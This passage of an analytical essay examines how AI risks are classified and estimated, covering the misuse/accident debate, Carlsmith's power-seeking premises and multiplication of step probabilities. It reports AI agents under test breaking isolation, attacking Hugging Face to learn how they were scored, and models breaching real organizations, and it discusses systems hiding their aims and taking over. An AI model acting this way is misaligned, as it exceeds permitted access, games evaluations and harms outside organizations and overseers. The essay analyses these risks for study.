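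The 30 per cent includes both risks that are neither intentional nor unintentional and entries whose source left the intention unclear, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each. The researchers classified the entries as the original documents presented them, usually with one person deciding on each entry, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

The figures also allow a rough test of the division between misuse and accidents. The most common combination is harm that people cause intentionally after deployment (18 per cent), followed by harm that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment (14 per cent). These are the textbook forms of misuse and accident. Including harm at other stages raises the shares to about 23 and 20 per cent, so more than half of the sorted entries fit neither description. Some of these are still easy to classify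 as misuse or accident, such as a developer's careless choice of training data, which is human and unintentional. Others are harder to classify, including harm that an AI system causes intentionally although nobody wanted it to.

Most of the documents cover only part of the ground, mentioning on average 8 of the Repository's 24 kinds of harm. Only 7 per cent include risks from many AI systems interacting, the category where the flash crash would belong. These figures count what people have written about. Slattery and colleagues did not estimate how likely or severe the risks are, so a gap in the lists could be harmless or very dangerous.

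### Known risks taken for private gain

The Repository treats an unclear intention as missing information. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that the intention behind most of the danger is clear enough, and that "accident" and "misuse" misdescribe it. His post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) compares existential risk from AI to climate change. Few people burn fuel in order to warm the planet, but the warming is a foreseeable result.

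Krueger expects developers to release AI systems recklessly unless regulation stops them, because most of the cost of a disaster would fall on other people. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse makes it sound as if someone set out to destroy the world. He thinks the truth is more mundane, and that most people are somewhat selfish and so "willing to trade some x-risk for a large personal benefit". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

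The private cost of releasing a dangerous model can be far smaller than the public cost, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten owners would each earn a billion dollars by releasing a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. They know the odds and do not want anyone to die. Suppose also that an average person would want 10,000 dollars to accept that risk. Even if each owner wanted a hundred times as much, a million dollars, all ten would still find the release well worth the risk. But compensating the other eight billion people would take 80 trillion dollars, while the owners' total profit would be 10 billion.

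A government may also accept a known risk of accidents to avoid losing a war, rather than for private gain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention Bob Work, a policymaker who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He said the United States would probably adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machines' speed.

Several AI safety researchers replied to Krueger in the comments. Steven Byrnes said that people need some way to distinguish two situations in which an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) kills everyone. In the first, the people who switched it on wanted this, and in the second they did not. Specialists may find it obvious that they are discussing the second, but in Byrnes's experience newcomers keep assuming the first, even after many corrections.

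Rob Bensinger gave the same test a more general form, based on whether the AI does something sufficiently bad and whether its developers intended it. He applied this to the hard case of a person who tries to become dictator with the help of an AI but fails to align it. Bensinger counts the resulting disaster as an accident. The person's plans make no difference if he cannot carry them out, since events will go much as they would have with a well-meaning developer.

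That is a sensible rule for someone who works on alignment, since the technical failure is the same whoever is using the model. It is less helpful to someone deciding who should have access to powerful models, because keeping the model from the would-be dictator would have prevented the disaster as surely as aligning it would have.

Rohin Shah disputed that the word "accident" implies less blame when a company releases a product. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and they still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it suggests that the problem was in the system and no particular person or company did anything wrong. He agreed that "accident" implies less blame in situations that have nothing to do with releasing a product. Krueger called this a good point about rhetoric, but worried that the alternative to "structural" would lead people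 to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Other suggested words also have drawbacks. One commenter proposed "recklessness". Bensinger answered that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for someone else. He himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

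Much of this is an argument about connotations, as Byrnes suspected. He asked whether Krueger would still object if "accident" were defined as an incident that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI's code did not specifically intend. Krueger said he would, because the definition still assumes that there is such a thing as "the AGI code", with identifiable people who run it, and that rules out some possible disasters. Critch and Russell put diffusion of responsibility first in their tree for a similar reason. Krueger also thought that readers would slip back into taking "accident" to mean something unforeseen.

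Krueger also asked Bensinger whether "intend" means that the developers wanted the outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. If it means wanting, then "accident" covers every catastrophe that nobody wanted, including the one the ten owners knowingly risked. The two categories then cover every case without overlapping. But almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so nearly all extinction risk counts as accident, and the division hardly separates extinction risks from one another. It is more useful for other kinds of existential catastrophe because, as Bensinger pointed out, somebody might well want a permanent global dictatorship.

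Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI. He described a war in which generals on both sides tell an AGI to win, even if that means killing the enemy's people and bystanders, and the two systems together kill everyone. Neither system did anything its own side had ruled out, so he would not call the result an accident, but he did not necessarily want to call the generals bad actors either. He still thinks these are edge cases, and that an AI which seeks power and kills everyone clearly counts as unintended. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended human extinction. The generals intended some of the killing but not all of it, so the case can't be classified by asking whether the outcome was intended, yes or no.

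None of this establishes Krueger's larger claim that the great majority of the danger is structural. He gives reasons to expect reckless behaviour but doesn't estimate the structural share of the risk, and no such share exists if structure is a perspective on every risk. The replies don't refute his narrower point that "misuse" and "accident" leave out the wide range of attitudes between wanting a catastrophe and being unable to foresee it.

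A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the law has terms for the cases between intent and accident. These are oblique intent (the person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect), recklessness (the person knows that it might) and negligence (the person should have known). An accident is harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The same commenter objects to the post's claim that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realized that switching off the brakes would probably make the car less safe.

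One of the post's authors accepted the criticism and came to think that sorting risks into categories had mostly added confusing abstraction. When something goes wrong, the cause is often a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. One could still call a case misuse if the cause was mostly malice, an accident if it was mostly incompetence, and structural if it was mostly incentives, but nobody has defined "mostly".

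### Three incidents

Incidents in 2025 and 2026 make it possible to try these rules on real events. None of the three below was an existential catastrophe.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group gave Claude a false account of the work's purpose.

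Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation, also in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

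On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure, harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

| Incident | Did the developers or users intend the harm? | Immediate cause | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The users did | People directed an AI system to attack | States gain from spying on one another |
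| Hugging Face break-in | No | Agents left the limits of a test and attacked an outside company | The agents were trying to learn how the test was scored |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | No | Misconfigured tests let models reach real organizations | Developers need realistic tests, and outsiders bear part of the cost of mistakes |

Judged by intention, the espionage campaign was misuse and the other two were accidents. Byrnes's and Bensinger's test gives the same result, and every scheme that takes the user into account also classifies the campaign as misuse. In the Repository, it would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, which is the most common combination.

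The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whose intention counts. No one at OpenAI wanted it, so it was an ordinary accident if only human intention counts. But Slattery and colleagues call an outcome intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the entity pursuing the goal can be an AI system. By that definition, if the agents expected to get in, the break-in was an intentional act by AI. If the agents had been running on an unreleased model, it would also have occurred before deployment. Fewer than 2 per cent of the sorted entries are classed as intentional, caused by AI and occurring before deployment.

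Sorting by immediate cause separates the two accidents. In Anthropic's tests, the known failure was in the set-up, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call an organizational risk. How far the models were also at fault depends on whether they knew their targets were real. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise has made a factual mistake, while one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway has a problem with its aims. In the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI did not keep its agents isolated, which is an organizational failure, and the agents sought information about the scoring by means nobody had approved, which belongs under rogue AIs. Either stronger isolation or better alignment might have stopped them.

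The espionage campaign also involved more than misuse. The attackers meant harm, but they needed the model to cooperate, and they misled it to make it do so. A developer who treats the case only as misuse might concentrate on identifying and banning malicious customers, and neglect the model's failure to recognize what it was doing. That failure is a technical fault of the kind that people who work on accidents try to fix.

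Critch and Russell's tree is hard to apply to the campaign for a different reason. Its questions are about the AI's creators. If the creator is Anthropic, which did not intend harm but has long warned that AI poses serious risks to society, the answers lead to "willful indifference", a harsh description of a company whose customer deceived its product. If the creator is the group that directed Claude and built the campaign around it, the answers lead to "state weaponization". The second reading is more natural, but it stretches "creator" to include a user.

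Sorting by incentive groups cases that the other methods separate. If Anthropic had caught this group a year earlier, other states would still have had the same reasons to spy and access to similar tools. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, that part of the problem is structural. In the Hugging Face case, as METR describes it, the incentive acted on the AI agents themselves, because training that rewards high scores gives a system reason to find out what produces them. Older discussions of structural risk considered only pressure on people and governments.

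Competition may also have affected how carefully the two companies set up their tests, since checking takes time that a rival might use to get ahead, but this is a guess. In the Uber case, investigators identified a particular decision and the pressure on the engineers who made it. Calling either test incident structural in the same sense would require similar evidence about who decided what, and why.

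Krueger's question about what people knew applies to all of these cases, and the answer changes over time. The first time AI agents under test break into an outside company, the developer may be able to say it had not foreseen this. After July 2026, no major developer could say so. Even if a second such break-in had the same immediate cause and nobody wished to do harm, it would be closer to negligence or recklessness than to an accident.

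## Can the chance of catastrophe be found by multiplying the steps?

A forecaster can avoid most of these sorting problems by estimating the probability of one kind of catastrophe at a time. For AI takeover, a common method is to list the steps that would lead to it and multiply their probabilities. This is valid only if each step's probability is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. People find such probabilities hard to estimate, and their errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

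### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with faulty objectives may have a reason to seek power and to stop people from taking it back.

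He gave each of six premises a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the premises before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
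4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. The two premises at 40 per cent, on the difficulty of alignment and on disempowerment, lower it the most. On alignment, Carlsmith thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would expose many faults before anyone deployed a system. A system might hide its aims, but only if it had a reason to want deployment and nobody caught it. On disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of everyone on Earth.

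He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

The estimate also leaves out other risks from AI, such as AI giving power to the wrong people, or misaligned systems causing a catastrophe without seeking power. One reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, estimated a 30 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and a 35 to 40 per cent chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

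### How far the estimates spread

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about the same premises. The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with the superforecasters' and with those of three reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and David Thorstad.

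| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 25% | 75% |
| Incentives are strong | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 65% | 30% |
| Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 95% | 20% | 0.5% |
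| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much less worried about the second. Part of the gap is about ethics, because whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends on what is valuable as well as on what would happen. Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that question. He said their answers had moved him somewhat, but not heavily.

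Two of the overall estimates are higher than the product of the steps above them. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2 per cent, while their median answer to the overall question was 1 per cent. This alone doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. He thought multiplying steps tends to give too low an answer.

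All these figures date from 2021 to 2023, and later events have supported some premises more than others. The premise about incentives has the most support, since the leading companies now compete to build systems that plan and act on their own. The premise that APS systems will be possible by 2070 also looks much more likely than it did. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI did most of the work, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated an attack over three days. Neither incident proves that AI systems are better than the best human hackers, but with more than forty years left, a 65 per cent chance now seems too low.

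The Hugging Face agents also took access nobody meant them to have, which is a small-scale case of what the middle premises describe. But this happened during a test, the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and the incident is weak evidence of how hard alignment will be. Nothing that has happened so far settles the last two premises.

Setting the first two premises to 100 per cent would raise Carlsmith's product from 5 to about 10 per cent if the later premises kept their probabilities, but those should probably rise too. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have less time to learn how to align them. Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, said he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070.

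### Three errors with one name

Critics say that dividing a catastrophe into a long chain of steps leads people to estimate its probability as much too low. They call this the *multiple stage fallacy*, a phrase associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It covers three errors, each with its own remedy, and Carlsmith warned of all three.

One mistake in multiplying the steps is failing to update each step's probability on the earlier steps. Suppose a jar holds a hundred jelly beans, which are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance that every bean is blue is one in three. Someone who multiplied together a one-in-three chance for each bean would get a number close to zero. That would be wrong because, if the first bean is blue, the others are certain to be blue.

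Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. If Trump got through the first few, the most likely explanation was that he was a better campaigner than Silver had thought, which would help him in all the later stages too. Soares argues that the same holds for AI. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, something is probably driving events in that direction, so the remaining steps should look much more likely than they did at the start.

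This adjustment is hard to make in one's head, partly because the evidence may favour a rival view that one does not fully understand. One forum writer compares this to a trader who bets against the market on a different company every day and loses three times. The trader may have had separate reasons for each bet and still see nothing wrong with the reasons for the fourth, but the losses are evidence that market prices reflect something the trader has missed. Likewise, a sceptic who is wrong about the first three steps towards takeover has reason to trust the pessimists more about the fourth, even if the sceptic can't reconstruct their reasoning.

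Another error is treating optional steps as required. Multiplying the steps gives only the chance of a catastrophe that includes every one of them, so a catastrophe that skips a step goes uncounted. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a company might accidentally release a system that nobody would have chosen to deploy. Carlsmith therefore described his 5 per cent as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Soares thought that such cases deserved more weight, and mentioned that a catastrophe might also violate one of the conditions in other strange and surprising ways.

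The third error is avoiding extreme probabilities. A claim with a 90 per cent chance of being true can be rewritten as a chain of 24 smaller claims. Their probabilities must average about 99.6 per cent to multiply to 90 per cent. Many people would hesitate to go that high and might say 95 per cent, which still sounds confident but lowers the product to 29 per cent.

Soares suspected that something like this explained Carlsmith's result. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50 per cent, so the probability of all n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's answer of 5 per cent lies between the two.

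Carlsmith had tried to check for this by writing a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is 4.6 per cent, almost the same as his six-step answer. If Soares's explanation were right, it should have been much higher. The check is weak, though, because Carlsmith already knew the six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares himself got 77 per cent from the three premises and 69 per cent from the six, a larger difference, which he took as a sign that he too was prone to the fallacy.

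Soares's estimate remains far from Carlsmith's in both versions, mostly because they disagree about what will happen. Soares expects few disasters that cost a trillion dollars but go no further, because he thinks AI abilities will pass quickly from too weak to do such damage to strong enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this point and was considering a higher probability for the premise about disempowerment. Raising it alone from 40 to 80 per cent would double the product.

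### Which outcome needs every condition?

The obvious reply to the charge of fallacy is that the product rule is a theorem. If every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the steps before it, multiplying them gives the right answer however many there are. Using fewer steps doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Carlsmith notes, a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many separate things have to happen.

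Soares has a deeper objection, which is that Carlsmith applied "and" to the wrong outcome. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe needs six things to happen and survival needs only one of them to fail. Soares sketches the reverse, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three conditions hold: it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent. The chance of survival is then 22.5 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5. (These are not his own estimates. He made them up to show how the form affects the answer.)

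*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites his later essay, from July 2022, as its disjunctive example. That essay gives a longer list of requirements for success, including a way to use early AI systems to stop anyone from destroying the world with later ones, and a real say for alignment researchers in how companies build AI.

Carlsmith answered that the three conditions in the earlier sketch are not all necessary. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The sketch treats optional steps as required, an error that in this case makes the forecast too gloomy. Suppose humanity would still have a 30 per cent chance of surviving if one or more of the conditions failed. Its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 per cent, which is about twice the 22.5 per cent obtained by multiplying the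 three probabilities.

A critic of the 2022 essay objected that some of its requirements seem very likely to hold if the others do, and that at least one, that there are alignment researchers whose work feeds into AI development, seems to hold already. The number of requirements therefore shows little about the chance of survival. If survival depends on ten conditions all holding, its chance is 11 per cent when each condition has an 80 per cent chance, but 82 per cent when each has a 98 per cent chance.

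The same critic points out that any event can be written as a string of "ands" or a string of "ors", so counting the "ands" or "ors" cannot show how likely the event is. Carlsmith mostly agreed, but thought that some claims are conjunctive by nature. For example, if someone predicts that on New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply. It takes skill to choose steps that a person could be uncertain about for separate reasons, and to make any shared cause its own step.

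The critic's own model uses both forms. For a single AGI project to cause a catastrophe, the AI must have goals that give it a reason to take over, its developers must fail to align it, it must get access to the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to win. The critic gives these steps probabilities of 35, 25, 75 and 80 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent for the first project. But there will be many projects, and one failure is enough, so the critic's estimate for all of them together is about 25 per cent. If every project carried the same independent risk, five or six would produce about that total. The critic expects more projects than that, but also expects the risk to fall as developers gain experience and the outcomes to be strongly correlated.

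### Do the answers move together?

The forum writer who gave the trader example also looked for evidence in the reviewers' answers to Carlsmith. The writer converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds (a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100 per cent) and calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of premises were correlated. Most of the correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too, even though each probability was supposed to assume that the earlier premises were true.

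Shared hunches could explain this. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system could win quickly. Someone who thinks people usually put money ahead of caution will give high probabilities both to strong incentives for building APS systems and to companies deploying dangerous ones. The writer warned readers to put almost no trust in the calculation, which covered only about a dozen people, left one of them out, and relied on a guess about how Soares would have divided his combined answers.

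Even from a large sample, we would learn about forecasters rather than about AI. Carlsmith saw no obvious reason why the true difficulty of alignment should depend on when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. But correlations in forecasters' answers still matter to anyone who doesn't know which forecaster to believe, as the reviewers' figures show. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for every premise. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 per cent.

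Someone who thinks that each reviewer is equally likely to be right should use the higher figure, because averaging each premise separately mixes optimists with pessimists, as though an optimist could be right about alignment and a pessimist about damage. But Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three-quarters of the higher figure. Without their estimates, the two methods give 2.8 and 3.9 per cent.

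### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI and a difficulty for each. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, but recent progress and investment suggest otherwise. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research, but every country and company has a reason to continue it. In *alignment*, powerful systems exist and their goals keep them from destroying humanity, but competition for resources and human attempts to control them make this harder to achieve. In *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity, but stronger systems require ever more reliable safeguards.

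One success is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

The probability of doom is the product of four probabilities: that there is no technical plateau, that there is no ban given no technical plateau, that alignment fails given neither a plateau nor a ban, and that oversight fails given no plateau, no ban and failed alignment.

Cappelen and colleagues explain the conditional terms by imagining a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. If both send a boat, it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. The castaway's chances depend on whether the second company would send a boat even if the first did not.

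They then work out what different forecasters would conclude. The table shows the chance of success each forecaster gives to each layer, assuming the previous layers have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
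| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Another forecaster thinks that each layer has between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of success. The paper gives the chance of doom as roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be about 32 per cent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power; 24 per cent would be the result for five layers. The paper also gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the pessimist's chance of doom divided by the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34.39 per cent for the pessimist and 99.99 per cent for the optimist, which differ by a factor of about three.

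Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent can get below 5 per cent only by giving alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties they describe make such confidence hard to justify. Their argument depends on those difficulties, because the numbers in the table are only illustrations. The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent is four 50 per cent chances multiplied together. The paper allows for a fifth layer of "other survival stories", and if that too had a 50 per cent chance, the answer would fall to about 3 per cent.

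The conclusion is also less similar to Carlsmith's 5 per cent than it seems. He estimated the risk up to 2070, while they consider the next few thousand years. He also counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while they exclude cases in which AI systems rule but leave people considerable freedom in their own lives.

### What the four layers leave out

Some of these layers protect against misuse better than others. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau as AI never becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists. An effective ban would also keep AI below that level. They define alignment and oversight in terms of the AI's goals, so a perfectly obedient system could satisfy both and still help a terrorist group make a pathogen.

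They suggest that if AI gave only a little extra help to an already very dangerous group, one could say that something other than AI had destroyed humanity, and add that risk separately. But the total would then omit some danger that exists only because of AI. On the moderate optimist's numbers, there is an 18.75 per cent chance that powerful AI systems exist and either alignment or oversight succeeds. The model counts all these futures as safe. If one in ten of them ended in a catastrophe through misuse, the chance of doom would rise from 6.25 to about 8 per cent.

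In a published reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau might not bring safety either. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* risks, in which someone with central control brings about a sudden catastrophe, such as nuclear war, and *accumulative* risks, in which many connected systems gradually weaken until a shock brings them down, as in a financial crisis. If AI never became much more capable than it is now, the first layer would have held, but the widespread use of AI in politics, the economy and the armed forces could still make societies fragile and leave humanity in danger.

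This also changes how a ban might come about. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than calm reflection to persuade people to ban dangerous research. Vredenburgh replies that a slowly weakening system may produce no such warning. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules until the whole system was close to collapse. She recommends testing societies for weakness in advance, as central banks now test whether commercial banks could survive a shock.

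She agrees that reflection is unlikely to produce a ban, partly because each decision to release a slightly better system adds very little risk. A government that follows the precautionary principle avoids policies with a significant chance of very serious harm, but the principle may never apply to any single release. For example, if each of a thousand releases carries an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. A government that would allow each release on its own might forbid all thousand if it judged them together.

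### When the layers fail together

The product for the four layers is only as accurate as its conditional probabilities, and an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy", and nobody knows which. Each layer fails 90 per cent of the time in a hard world and 10 per cent of the time in an easy one. Within either world, the layers fail independently.

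Each layer fails half the time overall, so a forecaster who studied the layers one by one might multiply 0.5 by itself four times and get 6.25 per cent. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.3281,

or about 33 per cent, more than five times as much.

The product rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates at each step. The first layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the probability that the world is hard rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The second layer then has an 82 per cent chance of failing, the third 89 per cent and the fourth 90 per cent. Multiplying these four numbers gives 33 per cent again.

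The hard world matches the pessimist's row in Cappelen and colleagues' table, and the easy world matches the strong optimist's. Someone who cannot decide between these two forecasters should put the chance of doom at about 33 per cent, rather than assume 50 per cent for every layer as the moderate optimist does.

Extra layers also help less than the simple calculation suggests. A fifth layer that failed in the same pattern would reduce the chance of doom only from 33 to about 30 per cent, because it would nearly always fail in the hard world, where it was needed.

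It is uncertain whether the real layers behave like this. A long rivalry between states could make it harder to agree on a ban and to give researchers time for alignment and oversight, so the layers would tend to fail together. But the failure of one layer can also make the next more likely to hold. Carlsmith expects visible failures of alignment to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, just as nuclear accidents led several countries to use less nuclear power. Suppose alignment and oversight each fail half the time, but failures of alignment frighten people so much that oversight fails in only 30 per cent of those cases. Both then fail 15 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent we would get if the failures were independent.

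Soares doubted that people would respond so well. He pointed out that the coronavirus pandemic cost about ten trillion dollars and predicted that even this would not persuade governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith answered that a rogue AI that killed fifty million people would cause a much stronger reaction.

An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report suggested that the first warning that makes people take AI seriously might come from deliberate misuse rather than from a misaligned system. The reviewer objected that the report ignored correlations between misuse and misalignment. If the reviewer is right, the chance of takeover depends partly on whether such misuse happens, which is not one of the listed steps towards takeover.

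## Does reducing one danger from AI increase another?

A frightening case of misuse might lead people to guard against AI takeover. But work that keeps AI systems from taking over may also make them better tools for people who want power over others. If so, misalignment and misuse can't be separated in practice, even if they can be defined separately.

### The alignment dilemma

The philosopher Simon Friederich set out this worry in 2023, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine it as a dilemma. By AGI they mean a system that has goals and surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, which is more than the term often implies. The dilemma has five steps:

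1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. Misaligned AGI would probably do so, since power helps with almost any goal and people might get in its way.
3. AGI aligned with a group does what that group wants, so the group could dominate everyone else.
4. Someone who holds that much power will eventually abuse it.
5. AGI therefore threatens catastrophe whether or not it is aligned.

Some philosophers doubt the second step. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power is generally no more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity would have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to humans. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals (such as "maximize pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight"), for which extra power stays useful. Other critics expect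 AGI to act on a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than pursue one goal consistently. The reply is that such a system would still need to plan to count as AGI, and that it would learn through planning what power is good for.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare misaligned AGI to aliens who are about to arrive with the means to enslave us. Even if every argument that the aliens were hostile was flawed, we would still have good reason to worry. The comparison supports caution but doesn't show that takeover is likely, and they claim only that the argument for the second step is credible.

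Friederich argues for the fourth step by comparing how long the two dangers last. Misaligned AGI is most dangerous when it first appears, and the danger mostly ends once people know how to align such systems. But people may be tempted to abuse aligned AGI for as long as it exists. Its first operators may be kind, but they can change, and others will replace them. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were a constant 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would reach 50 per cent after 69 years. The yearly chance could fall, however, if laws and defences improve. Friederich hopes for AGI that serves society as a whole and resists control by any particular person.

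### Why it is a tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there may well be a tradeoff between the two risks, but that it depends on circumstances and doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment". The third step assumes that AGI is aligned with one group, which leaves others outside it. If the group includes every being with moral claims, nobody is left out, and perfect alignment no longer implies that anyone's interests count for nothing. (The system would still need some way to settle conflicts among the beings it served.)

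Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might share human aims well enough not to seize power, but not follow orders reliably enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Another might obey well enough to help with one devastating attack and still be misaligned enough to take over later.

The risks also depend on whether the system's goals keep up with changes in what people want. A system with *static* alignment keeps the group's original goals even if the group changes its mind, while the goals of a system with *dynamic* alignment change with the group's. Imagine a government that sincerely supports free elections when it builds its AGI, then decides a few years later to cancel one. A dynamically aligned system would help cancel it. A statically aligned system would still have the goal of holding the election, and might refuse. But if the government had begun with a foolish goal and later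 thought better of it, the static system would keep pursuing that goal, leaving the government with a misaligned AGI. Static alignment therefore carries more risk of takeover, and dynamic alignment more risk of misuse. The same problem affects *corrigible* systems, which allow people to correct them. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, but a system that lets the right people change its goals may also let the wrong people do so.

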